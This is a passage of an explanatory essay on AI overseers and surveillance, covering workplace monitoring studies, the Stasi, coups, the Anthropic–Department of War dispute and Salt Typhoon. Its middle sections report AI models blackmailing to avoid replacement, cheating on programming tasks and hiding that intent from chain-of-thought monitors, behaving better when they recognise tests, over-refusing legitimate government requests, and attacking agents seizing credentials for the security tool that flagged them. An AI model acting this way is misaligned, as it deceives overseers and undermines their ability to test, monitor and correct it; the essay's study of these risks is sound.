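A shared overseer can also break down. CrowdStrike, a security company, sells software called Falcon that watches computers for signs of attack. To do this, Falcon runs in the most privileged part of the operating system, where a crash stops the whole machine.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a routine update describing new attack methods to look for. The update required 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had failed to catch the mismatch, and the company sent this kind of update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first.

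Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it. Many that had already crashed couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction, so staff had to restart them by hand and delete the faulty file. The affected organisations had no common owner and didn't pool their business records, but depending on the same supplier's software was enough to stop them all on the same morning.

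An overseer that must approve every action in advance would create a similar dependence. If it stopped working, its owner would have to either halt everything or let actions proceed unmonitored. Companies that share an overseer would have to make that choice at the same time.

### What one judge does better

Relying on many separate judges can be very unfair too. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that in one immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Whether an applicant received asylum or was deported could depend on which judge got the case. A single model applies one standard to everyone, so an employee's treatment wouldn't depend on which manager read the log.

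But a language model isn't automatically consistent. It can judge the same conduct differently depending on how someone describes it, and the monitor in the Mythos 5 incident became far more lenient once it saw the model's reasoning. Consistency also helps only if the standard is good. MiDAS applied the same bad rules to tens of thousands of people.

A stronger argument for a single judge is that people can test it thoroughly. An investigator can give a model the same log a thousand times, changing only the employee's name or nationality, and see whether the verdict changes. Nobody can do this with a human manager, who remembers the earlier versions and may guess the purpose of the test. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that when every employer uses the same hiring algorithm, investigators can trace discrimination directly to its ranking, whereas with many algorithms the outcome depends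 on how their rankings interact.

Using one monitor can also make errors easier to measure, because confirmed cases of misconduct are scarce and investigators don't have to divide them. If a monitor misses 5% of 1,000 confirmed cases, they can estimate its miss rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. If they divide those cases among ten monitors that look at different kinds of records, each gets only 100 and the margin grows to about 4.3 points. It is then hard to distinguish a monitor that misses 2% from one that misses 8%. This advantage disappears if the monitors can all read the same cases.

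When investigators find a fault in a single monitoring system, they can correct it everywhere at once. If a hundred companies run their own monitors, each has to learn about the problem and fix it, and some never will. Training a thousand human reviewers not to make a particular mistake takes months and only partly works.

But someone has to notice the fault first, which is harder with only one system. When two systems disagree about a case, at least one of them is wrong, so investigators know where to look. The owner of a single system has to find errors in other ways, such as planting known cases, having people investigate a random sample without seeing the system's verdicts, or checking which of its accusations hold up on appeal. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a single system could combine the verdicts of many different algorithms and keep most of the benefit of diversity, though they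 doubt that this is practical. Combining verdicts would also help only to the extent that the algorithms make different errors.

The ability to change every copy at once also made the CrowdStrike outage so large. CrowdStrike then began releasing such updates in stages, starting with a small group of computers. The developer of a shared overseer could do the same with changes to its judgement. For a few days, some people would face the old standard and others the new one, but this small inconsistency would give the developer a chance to catch a bad update before it reached everyone. However, a bad update to an overseer's judgement may be harder to spot than a crash. If the new version overlooks a kind of theft, the first sign might be fewer alarms, which could look like an improvement.

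## How people and AI systems behave when watched

Fewer alarms can also mean that the monitored people and agents have changed their behaviour because they are being watched. A clerk who knows that an AI model reads every log may stop stealing. She may also stop taking a shortcut that saved the company time, or stop writing down anything that could look bad. Supporters of broad monitoring often claim that it deters harm with few drawbacks. Testing this claim requires evidence about how monitoring affects ordinary conduct as well as theft.

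### Deterring theft and neglect

Suppose an employee could steal $1,000, and being punished for theft would cost her $10,000. If the company punishes 15% of thieves and no honest employees, the expected penalty for stealing is $1,500, which is more than she would gain. A company can deter thefts that it would probably fail to detect, as long as employees know the risk and the penalty is heavy.

Punishing innocent people weakens deterrence. If *G* is the gain from stealing, *L* is the penalty, and the company punishes a share *h* of thieves and a share *f* of honest employees, stealing doesn't pay when

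(*h* − *f*)*L* > *G*.

If the company in the example also punishes 8% of honest employees, stealing raises an employee's risk of punishment by only seven percentage points. That adds $700 in expected penalties, which is less than the employee gains by stealing.

Real workplaces provide some evidence that monitoring reduces theft. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants whose owners installed software that looked for signs of theft in servers' transactions. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those with and without it. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7%, which was worth far more than the theft the software had identified. Most of the change seems to have come from employees changing their behavior rather than from dismissals. Servers who could no longer steal easily may have put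 more effort into selling. But the companies chose when to install the software, so other changes made at the same time could explain some of the improvement.

Not everyone responds to the risk of being caught. Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002) experimentally varied how closely a company monitored its call-centre staff. Many of the staff cheated more when monitoring was weaker, but many didn't, and the difference was related to how well they thought the company treated them.

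The effect of monitoring can also depend on a reward or penalty. Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan (2012) studied rural Indian schools where teachers had to photograph themselves with their pupils each day, using cameras with tamper-proof time stamps. These teachers were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% in other schools. Their pay depended on how many days they attended, and the researchers attribute most of the improvement to this incentive.

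In Washington, DC, David Yokum and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned body cameras among more than 2,000 police officers and found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. This may be because officers didn't expect anyone to look at most of the footage. If so, an AI system that reviewed every recording might have more effect than the cameras alone. Consistent with this, a 2019 review by Eric Piza and colleagues found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with public security cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was larger where someone actively watched the screens.

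The benefit may not outlast the monitoring. Bradley Staats and colleagues (2017) studied hospitals that used electronic badges to record whether staff washed their hands. Staff washed their hands much more often at first, but the improvement later faded. When hospitals stopped the monitoring, staff washed their hands less often than before it began. Some may have come to see hand-washing as something they did for the monitor.

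### Effects on ordinary work

In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples with a total of 23,461 people. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, but found that it increases stress.

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) found much the same in 70 samples. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction. The two analyses cover the same field, so they probably share many studies and shouldn't count as independent results.

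A correlation of 0.11 is small. If a company monitored half of its staff, a randomly chosen monitored employee would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, instead of 50%. But Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies probably understate the effects on real employees.

Siegel and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or wasting the employer's resources. Deterrence should produce a negative correlation. The correlation may be positive because some employees retaliate against an employer who seems to distrust them, but it may also be positive because companies that already have more misconduct are more likely to install monitoring.

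The effect of monitoring on performance varies widely between workplaces. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version with 73 samples, put the average correlation at 0.05, but estimated that it ranges from about −0.18 to 0.28 across the middle 80% of settings. Monitoring for administrative or safety reasons was associated with better performance (0.16), and monitoring without any stated purpose with slightly worse performance (−0.07), though the second result could be due to chance. In call centres, *The Invisible Eye* found that employees assessed at shorter intervals had better call quality, but something else about those employees or their supervisors may explain the link.

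### A curtain around the production line

Monitoring can make work worse if people hide useful things from it. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a huge mobile phone factory in southern China, where managers could see across the whole floor. He placed students on the production lines as ordinary workers, and only three senior managers knew who they were.

The other workers soon taught the students faster ways of doing their jobs, and told them to go back to the official method whenever a manager came near. The workers thought explaining an improvement to management would take too long or get them into trouble. They also smoothed the figures on the board that showed each line's hourly output. One student reported that a worker always wrote 240, the target, without looking at the real count.

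Bernstein then had curtains put around two randomly chosen lines for five months. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, so the experiment compared four teams with 28 others. Average output behind the curtains rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, or about 11%, while the other lines stayed at around 218. In some of Bernstein's models, which adjust for differences between the lines, the gain was nearer 7%. Workers said they could fix small problems immediately, try out new ideas, and spend less time on interruptions and on hiding what they were doing.

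The size of the gain is uncertain because only two lines were behind curtains. The factory continued to track output electronically, and its analysts noticed the improvement within about a month. The experiment is therefore evidence against watching how people work, but not against measuring what they produce. An overseer that reads every message and compares every action with the written procedure would watch workers much more closely than any manager on that factory floor. It might well have flagged the shortcuts that kept production on target.

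People can also meet the standard an overseer measures while neglecting its purpose. Since December 2017, most American long-distance truck drivers have had to use electronic devices that log their driving hours, because tired drivers cause accidents. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller (2021) found that drivers then broke the limits on hours less often, but accidents didn't fall. Drivers at smaller companies also committed more unsafe driving offences such as speeding, perhaps to cover the same distance in less time.

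### Being judged by an algorithm

People may react differently to an AI overseer than to a human one. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, asked students to think up ideas for a theme park during a video call. They told some students that an AI was monitoring them and others that a research assistant was. During a group task, all the students received a message saying they weren't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone for five minutes.

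In an experiment by Schlund and Zitek with 157 students, those who thought an AI was watching produced 6.07 ideas on average, compared with 8.37 for those watched by a research assistant. They were also more likely to criticise the monitoring (31% against 7%). The "AI" was an account the researchers had set up, and it sent its message as text, while the research assistant delivered the message in person. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people and written messages for everyone, and the gap narrowed to 6.18 ideas against 7.74.

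Neither experiment included an unmonitored group, so the results don't show whether AI monitoring reduces output or human monitoring increases it. Five minutes of brainstorming is also a weak guide to how people would behave after years under an overseer.

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments in which people were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than tracking that involved humans, because tracking by technology alone felt less judgmental.

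The purpose of the monitoring may explain the difference. In another experiment by Schlund and Zitek, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. When the monitoring was to evaluate their performance, they felt less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person (2.49 against 2.85 on a seven-point scale). When it was only to give them feedback to help them improve, they felt about the same autonomy under both (3.18 against 3.03, a gap that could be due to chance). An AI overseer whose reports can lead to people losing their jobs is much closer to the evaluation case.

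Schlund and Zitek think people expect an algorithm to ignore context, so they feel they have to avoid anything it could misread. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025), a three-wave survey of 435 European online workers, also emphasises the loss of context as a reason workers resist or comply. The survey relied on workers' own reports, so it is weaker evidence of what monitoring causes than an experiment would be.

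### Avoiding what might look suspicious

Deterrence works best when people know exactly what is forbidden. If they know only that a model is looking for "suspicious" conduct, they may avoid lawful conduct too. This self-censorship matters most when those in power might use the records against their critics.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for self-censorship on Wikipedia after June 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed mass internet surveillance by the American government. He chose 48 articles on topics that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as dirty bombs. The articles had about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted one trend line to the monthly views before the revelations and another to those after. The gap between the lines implied an immediate drop in views of more than 30%.

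The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the data included only visits from desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. This is a strong objection to simply comparing average views before and after, but a weaker one to Penney's main result, because a gradual move to phones should change the slope of the trend rather than cause a sudden drop. Penney also ran the same analysis on all Wikipedia articles to check for a general decline.

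The effect of other news is harder to rule out. The bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013 may have temporarily increased interest in terrorism, which would make the later drop look bigger. The Snowden story may also have drawn readers to other topics. An earlier study of Google searches for sensitive terms, mentioned in The Signpost, found a fall of only 5%. Some people probably avoided these articles out of fear, but the true effect may have been well below 30%.

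### AI models that recognise a test

Developers test AI models before release, partly to see whether they deceive users or break rules. These tests are useful only if the model would behave the same way in real work. But tests often have recognisable features, such as invented companies and easy opportunities to break rules. A model rewarded in training for being careful in situations with these features may learn to be careful mainly in those situations. This could happen even if the model has no lasting plan to deceive anyone.

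Models have been able to recognise many tests for some time. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, told them apart with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Current models are much more capable, so this score is probably out of date.

An AI model can behave very differently when it concludes that it is being tested. In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive at a fictional company was about to replace it, and had the opportunity to blackmail the executive. Anthropic asked the model to consider first whether the situation was a test. It chose blackmail 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, and 6.5% when it concluded that it was a test. This difference doesn't prove that recognising the test prevented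 blackmail, because something else in the model's reasoning could have affected both its conclusion and its choice.

Apollo Research and OpenAI provided better evidence in September 2025, when they reported training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from users. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the models' reasoning to make them more aware of this possibility, and more common when they made them less aware. Apollo and OpenAI therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

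The rate at which a model mentioned being tested in its reasoning reportedly rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental OpenAI training run. This counts only what the model wrote down, so it may have recognised more tests. Other models may show a smaller or larger change.

Test results can be misleading if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In an invented example, a model breaks rules in 10% of the situations it treats as real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, the developer measures a rate of about 8.1%. If the next version recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 1.9%. The new version looks about four times safer, although it behaves no better in real work.

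This gives developers a reason to monitor real work as well as run tests, and to monitor all of it. If an agent is always monitored and acts as though it is, it matters less that it would behave worse unmonitored. But this argument depends on complete coverage, which OpenAI may not have had for its own coding agent. It also assumes that an agent's good behaviour in tests carries over to any work it knows is monitored, which the experiments above didn't show.

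### Training on a monitor's verdicts

A monitor can also change an AI model through training. If a developer uses the monitor's verdicts as a reward or penalty, training favours whatever the monitor approves of, which may be good conduct or bad conduct that the monitor misses.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought caught 95% of one kind of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever its chain of thought showed an intention to cheat. This reduced cheating somewhat at first, but with enough training the model still cheated often and its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

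The workers in Bernstein's factory knew who was watching and used the official method whenever a manager came near. A model's reasoning can also become less revealing, but penalties in training can cause this even if nobody ever tells the model about the monitor. A developer who penalises everything the monitor flags may therefore see fewer flags because the monitor has become less useful. One precaution is to keep some monitors out of training, so that the model is never rewarded for satisfying them.

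In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, had become less monitorable. A model's reasoning is monitorable to the extent that someone who reads it can tell what the model is doing and why. Penalties on reasoning are only one possible cause of a decline. Whatever the cause, an overseer that relies on Astra's chain of thought will learn less from it, and the absence of suspicious reasoning will be weaker evidence of good behaviour. The overseer must then rely more on the agent's actions, and the action-only monitor in Baker's experiment missed 40% of the cheating.

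### Watching people and watching machines

The strongest objections to monitoring people don't directly apply to current software. An employee has a private life and a claim to dignity, and constant monitoring can harm her even if the overseer makes no mistakes. An AI agent has no family or medical history to protect, and there is no good evidence that reading its logs causes it distress. Workplace law reflects this difference by protecting employees rather than their tools.

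AI agents, like AI overseers, are easier to test than people. A company can run copies of the same agent on the same task, tell only some of them that they are being monitored, and compare the results. Bernstein had to use undercover students and a curtain to learn how people worked when managers couldn't see them, and he could do it on only two production lines.

The case for deterrence is stronger for people than for AI agents, because an agent has no job to lose. A model may behave better in situations it recognises as tests, but this depends on its training, and a new version may respond differently. With agents, a company therefore has to rely more on blocking harmful actions and correcting the model than on the threat of being caught.

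This is a reason to watch agents more closely than people, but agents' logs also contain information about the people they work for. Suppose the claims handler asks her agent to move three meetings because she has a hospital appointment, and to help her draft a complaint about her manager. An overseer that reads the agent's log will see the appointment and the complaint, even if the company has promised never to monitor her own messages. The log may also contain customers' medical records, and those customers may not know that the company uses an agent.

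Monitoring an agent can therefore have the same effects on its user as monitoring her directly. If the claims handler learns that the overseer reads everything she tells the agent, she may stop asking the agent for help with anything sensitive, or use an assistant on her own phone instead. If she gives that assistant customers' files, the company will lose track of data it set out to protect.

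## Who controls the overseer

Suppose the overseer at the insurance company never makes a mistake. That accuracy makes it more dangerous when the chief executive asks which employees have discussed forming a union, and then which of them have written to a journalist, because both lists it gives her are correct.

The chief executive can also get rid of critics without accusing anyone falsely. Suppose each of the 2,000 employees has a 1% chance per working day of breaking some minor rule, for instance by sending a file to a private address. Over 250 working days, about 92% of them will break at least one. An overseer that catches every breach gives her a real breach to cite against almost anyone she wants to dismiss, whatever her motive.

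Most of this power comes from the chief executive's sole authority over the overseer. The pooled record adds to it, because she can search everyone's messages with one question. Whether one model or ten read the messages makes little difference if they all report to her.

### How labour limited surveillance

Watching a whole population used to take a lot of people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million, or one person in every 59. At that ratio, an American equivalent would need almost six million people.

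Even the Stasi had too few people to listen to everyone. If it had recorded half an hour of speech a day from each East German, listening to it all would have taken about a million people working eight-hour days, more than three times its employees and informers combined.

Software removes most of this labour. Half an hour of speech is roughly 4,500 words, or 6,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to price text. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, an AI model could read a half-hour transcript for every East German each day for about $10,000 a day. Transcribing the speech would cost more, but emails and chat messages are already text. A cheap model would also raise many false alarms, and someone would have to check them or accept the injustice of acting on them.

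Software also makes old records more useful. The Stasi left behind about 111 kilometres of files, and an officer with a new question had to search through paper for the answer. A language model can reread an entire archive for each new question.

There is some evidence that AI surveillance helps governments suppress protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition software after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But facial recognition does only part of what an AI overseer could do, and the authorities still needed police to act on the information it provided.

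Knowing about opposition isn't enough to stop it. The Stasi knew about the protests in Leipzig in the autumn of 1989, but on 9 October the state had too few people willing to use force against them. About 70,000 people marched through the city that night. Thousands of police and soldiers stood ready, but local leaders held them back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

### Officials who can refuse

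Anyone who wants to seize power, or keep it illegally, has so far needed many soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate. Some of them may refuse, delay or tell the press, and a leader who expects this may never give the order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle, because a leader needs far fewer of these people if AI systems can do their jobs. The paper warns especially about AI systems that obey one person rather than the law, loyalties secretly built into a model, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems.

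Suppose a leader needs 500 people to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is less than 1%. If AI replaces all but 20 of them, that chance rises to about 82%. An AI overseer lowers the leader's risk further, because it can identify the remaining doubters before they find each other.

People may refuse orders less often than this suggests. The Stasi's own staff did their jobs for almost forty years, and soldiers in Beijing fired on protesters in June 1989. Many officials also wait to see what their colleagues do before deciding. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that nonviolent campaigns succeeded much more often when members of the security forces changed sides, but some soldiers probably change sides because the regime is already losing. Still, a leader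 who isn't sure his soldiers will obey has a reason to be careful, and AI could remove that reason.

AI systems could also refuse orders. A leader who dismisses one reluctant general can often find another, but if a developer trained a model to reject plainly illegal orders, every copy might reject them. If someone retrained the model to obey, however, every copy would, so the amount of protection depends on who can change the model.

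A leader who relies on AI also has to trust it. Once he has dismissed the people who could check its work, he has little protection if it pursues goals of its own. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one could lose control to the AI, which would be no better for everyone else than if he had kept it.

Today's AI overseers can read and report, but police officers still have to make arrests. Davidson and colleagues' argument therefore applies to surveillance sooner than to force. A government could already use AI to replace many of the people who would once have read the mail, including those who might have objected.

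Experts take the general danger seriously. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 of them to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On average, the experts gave "power centralization" a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even if governments and companies take practical precautions. Only four other risks stayed above 10% in that scenario. However, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks a chance above 5%, which would imply at least a 71% chance of one or more catastrophes by late 2030 if the risks were independent. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but the estimates are still more useful as a ranking of worries than as forecasts.

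### A new purpose for old records

Nobody has to seize power to misuse an overseer. Its operator can simply start using it for something else, which is function creep.

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Phones, and later small tokens, exchanged Bluetooth signals and kept a list of nearby devices for 25 days. The government promised to use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told Parliament that the police could also obtain it for criminal investigations, under a general power in the Criminal Procedure Code. By then almost 80% of residents had the app or a token, and the government had announced plans to require one for entering many public places.

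The minister in charge of the programme said he hadn't been thinking of the Criminal Procedure Code when he gave the earlier assurance. The police had already used the power in a murder case. After a public outcry, Parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime and set a penalty of up to two years in prison for misusing it.

Many people would want the police to use such data to catch a murderer, so function creep doesn't always lead to bad uses. But Singaporeans had accepted the system on different terms, and the government told them of the change only after most of them had joined. No official had to act in bad faith, because an existing law overrode the promise. A court could likewise override an employer's promise never to use an overseer's logs in disciplinary cases by ordering the employer to produce them.

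An AI overseer would be easier to repurpose than the contact-tracing app TraceTogether. The app recorded only which devices had been near each other, so police who wanted to know what people had said would have needed another source. If an overseer reads messages, its operator only has to give it a new instruction to use them for another purpose, and the people it watches may not notice the change.

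### Anthropic and the Department of War

A government can also demand wider use of someone else's system. In 2026 the US Department of Defense clashed with Anthropic over how the department could use Claude.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy for government users, and in September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

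Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but thinks mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. His main concern is that AI can combine records that may each reveal little into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and for huge numbers of people. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argues that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI.

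The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance is illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to letting a supplier decide. It holds that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

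The two sides may have meant different things by mass surveillance. If the term means tapping millions of phones without warrants, the law already forbids it, and the department would have lost little by accepting Anthropic's ban. If it includes buying location records and having an AI analyse them, the law allows at least some of it, on Amodei's reading. A contract for all lawful uses would allow that too, and the government's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what counts as lawful.

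The department has a good case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. Voters can also remove a government that abuses surveillance, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic.

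The government did more than find another supplier. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label meant mainly for foreign adversaries. In March his department formally applied the label under two laws. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department.

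Anthropic sued twice, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of the designations. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports her finding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers. But she noted that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to provide Claude, which made little sense if he feared sabotage.

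On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law in this case covers anyone able to disrupt or manipulate a system, so the majority didn't require malicious intent. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) says the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the majority read the word "manipulate" too broadly.

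The second designation therefore remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials filed in support, warning that the ruling would let any administration punish companies that fall out of favour (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case.

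These rulings concern procurement and retaliation, so they don't settle whether the government may use AI for mass domestic surveillance. One company's refusal doesn't prevent it either. Amodei offered to help the department move to another provider, which might not ban such use. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomes the California ruling but argues that people's exposure to surveillance shouldn't depend on private contract negotiations. He wants Congress to set the limits.

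The case also provides some evidence on whether AI models could refuse orders as officials do. PJ Media reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says Anthropic later resolved these problems. The refusals seem to have been unwanted side effects of caution rather than resistance to abuse. Still, they show that a supplier can remove a model's refusals when a customer complains.

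The supplier also has power over the overseer. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. Whatever its legal merits, this is a fair concern about an overseer. A developer who can update an overseer can change what it flags for every customer, and a customer who can't inspect the model may not find out.

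### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

Someone whom neither the operator nor the government chose can also take control of an overseer. Since 1994, American law has required phone companies to build their networks so that the authorities can wiretap customers under a court order. In October 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into systems that several companies used for these wiretaps.

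The next month, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that the authorities had requested under court orders. The White House later said that the hackers had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies. China denied involvement.

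A list of wiretap targets is valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it could reveal which of its spies the Americans have discovered. However, the hackers had wide access to the companies' networks, and public accounts don't establish how much of the other stolen material came through the wiretap systems. The case is good evidence that intruders can reach a system built for lawful surveillance, but weaker evidence that the system made the rest of the theft possible.

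An intruder who controlled an AI overseer could ask it which employees have debts or secret affairs and might therefore give in to blackmail. He could also tell it to ignore his own activity. That is plausible, because during the attack on OpenAI's systems in July 2026, the agents obtained credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had flagged them.

Pooling is the main source of this danger, because one break-in is enough to get everything, and the larger prize justifies more effort.

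### Power that nobody uses

The employees may have lost something even if the chief executive never asks for her lists, no government makes demands and no intruder gets in.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defends the old idea that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do. Pettit calls this domination. His usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master may leave the slave alone for life, but the slave does as he likes only because the master allows it.

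On this view, the claims handler loses some freedom on the day her employer gains an unchecked power to search her messages, whether or not she feels she has to keep the chief executive happy or acts any differently. Domination therefore differs from self-censorship, which harms people only if they change their behaviour. Penney could look for self-censorship in Wikipedia's page views, but the same data couldn't reveal domination.

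Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, in separate 2008 essays, replied that Pettit doesn't need a new idea of freedom to explain what is wrong with having power over others. Such power usually makes interference more likely, and that likelihood already reduces people's freedom. On their view, if the chief executive would almost certainly never misuse the overseer, her employees would lose very little freedom.

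The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because few overseers will have a reliable director for long. The overseer's records and software remain when chief executives leave, companies are sold or governments lose elections, so an employee who completely trusts the current chief executive can still worry about the next one.

Thomas Simpson (2017) raises a harder problem for Pettit. Stopping a powerful body from interfering at will requires another group strong enough to restrain it, and that group could dominate people too. Pettit's test, however, allows for power as long as the people subject to it share control over it on equal terms. A company could fail this test even if everybody likes its chief executive, and a state could come close to passing it while running a good deal of surveillance.

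### Surveillance that protects

Pettit's theory can also be used to argue for surveillance, because private individuals can dominate each other. A woman whose former husband threatens to kill her is in his power even on days when he stays away. If the police can watch him and would arrive in time, he has less power over her. Defenders of lawful surveillance can therefore argue that it increases freedom as well as safety, provided that those who run it answer to the public.

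Some narrower systems seem to protect people. In 2005 Denmark began adding many more of the people it charged with crimes to its DNA database. Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø (2021) found that this reduced reoffending in the following year by up to 42%. But the database covered people the police had already charged, and it held little that could reveal their politics or friendships. The result supports targeted records much more than broad monitoring.

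An overseer can also watch officials. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying agency, described to a senator 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused its surveillance systems. One man had listened to the calls of several foreign women over about five years, and the agency found out only after one of them, a government employee he was sleeping with, became suspicious. On his first day with access, another man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and an audit caught him four days later.

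These cases suggest that checking every search would deter and catch a lot of abuse for personal ends. Officials make far more searches than human auditors can read, but an AI overseer could check them all. It could also do this well, because a search for a former girlfriend's email usually has no connection with an official's assigned work. The objections to watching employees are weaker here, since officials who can read other people's messages have a power over the public that most employees don't.

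An overseer that watches officials gives power to whoever receives its reports. A president who controlled one could use it to find disloyal civil servants rather than corrupt ones. An overseer protects the public only if someone independent of both the officials and their superiors can see what it finds.

Auditing also works much less well against abuse that those in charge have approved. For years, the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls with permission from a secret court. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised this. An overseer that checked each analyst's searches against the agency's rules would have found nothing wrong with the programme, because the rules allowed it. The public learned of it in 2013 because Edward Snowden, one of the many people still needed to run the system, gave documents about it to journalists.

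## Proposals for one system that watches the whole world

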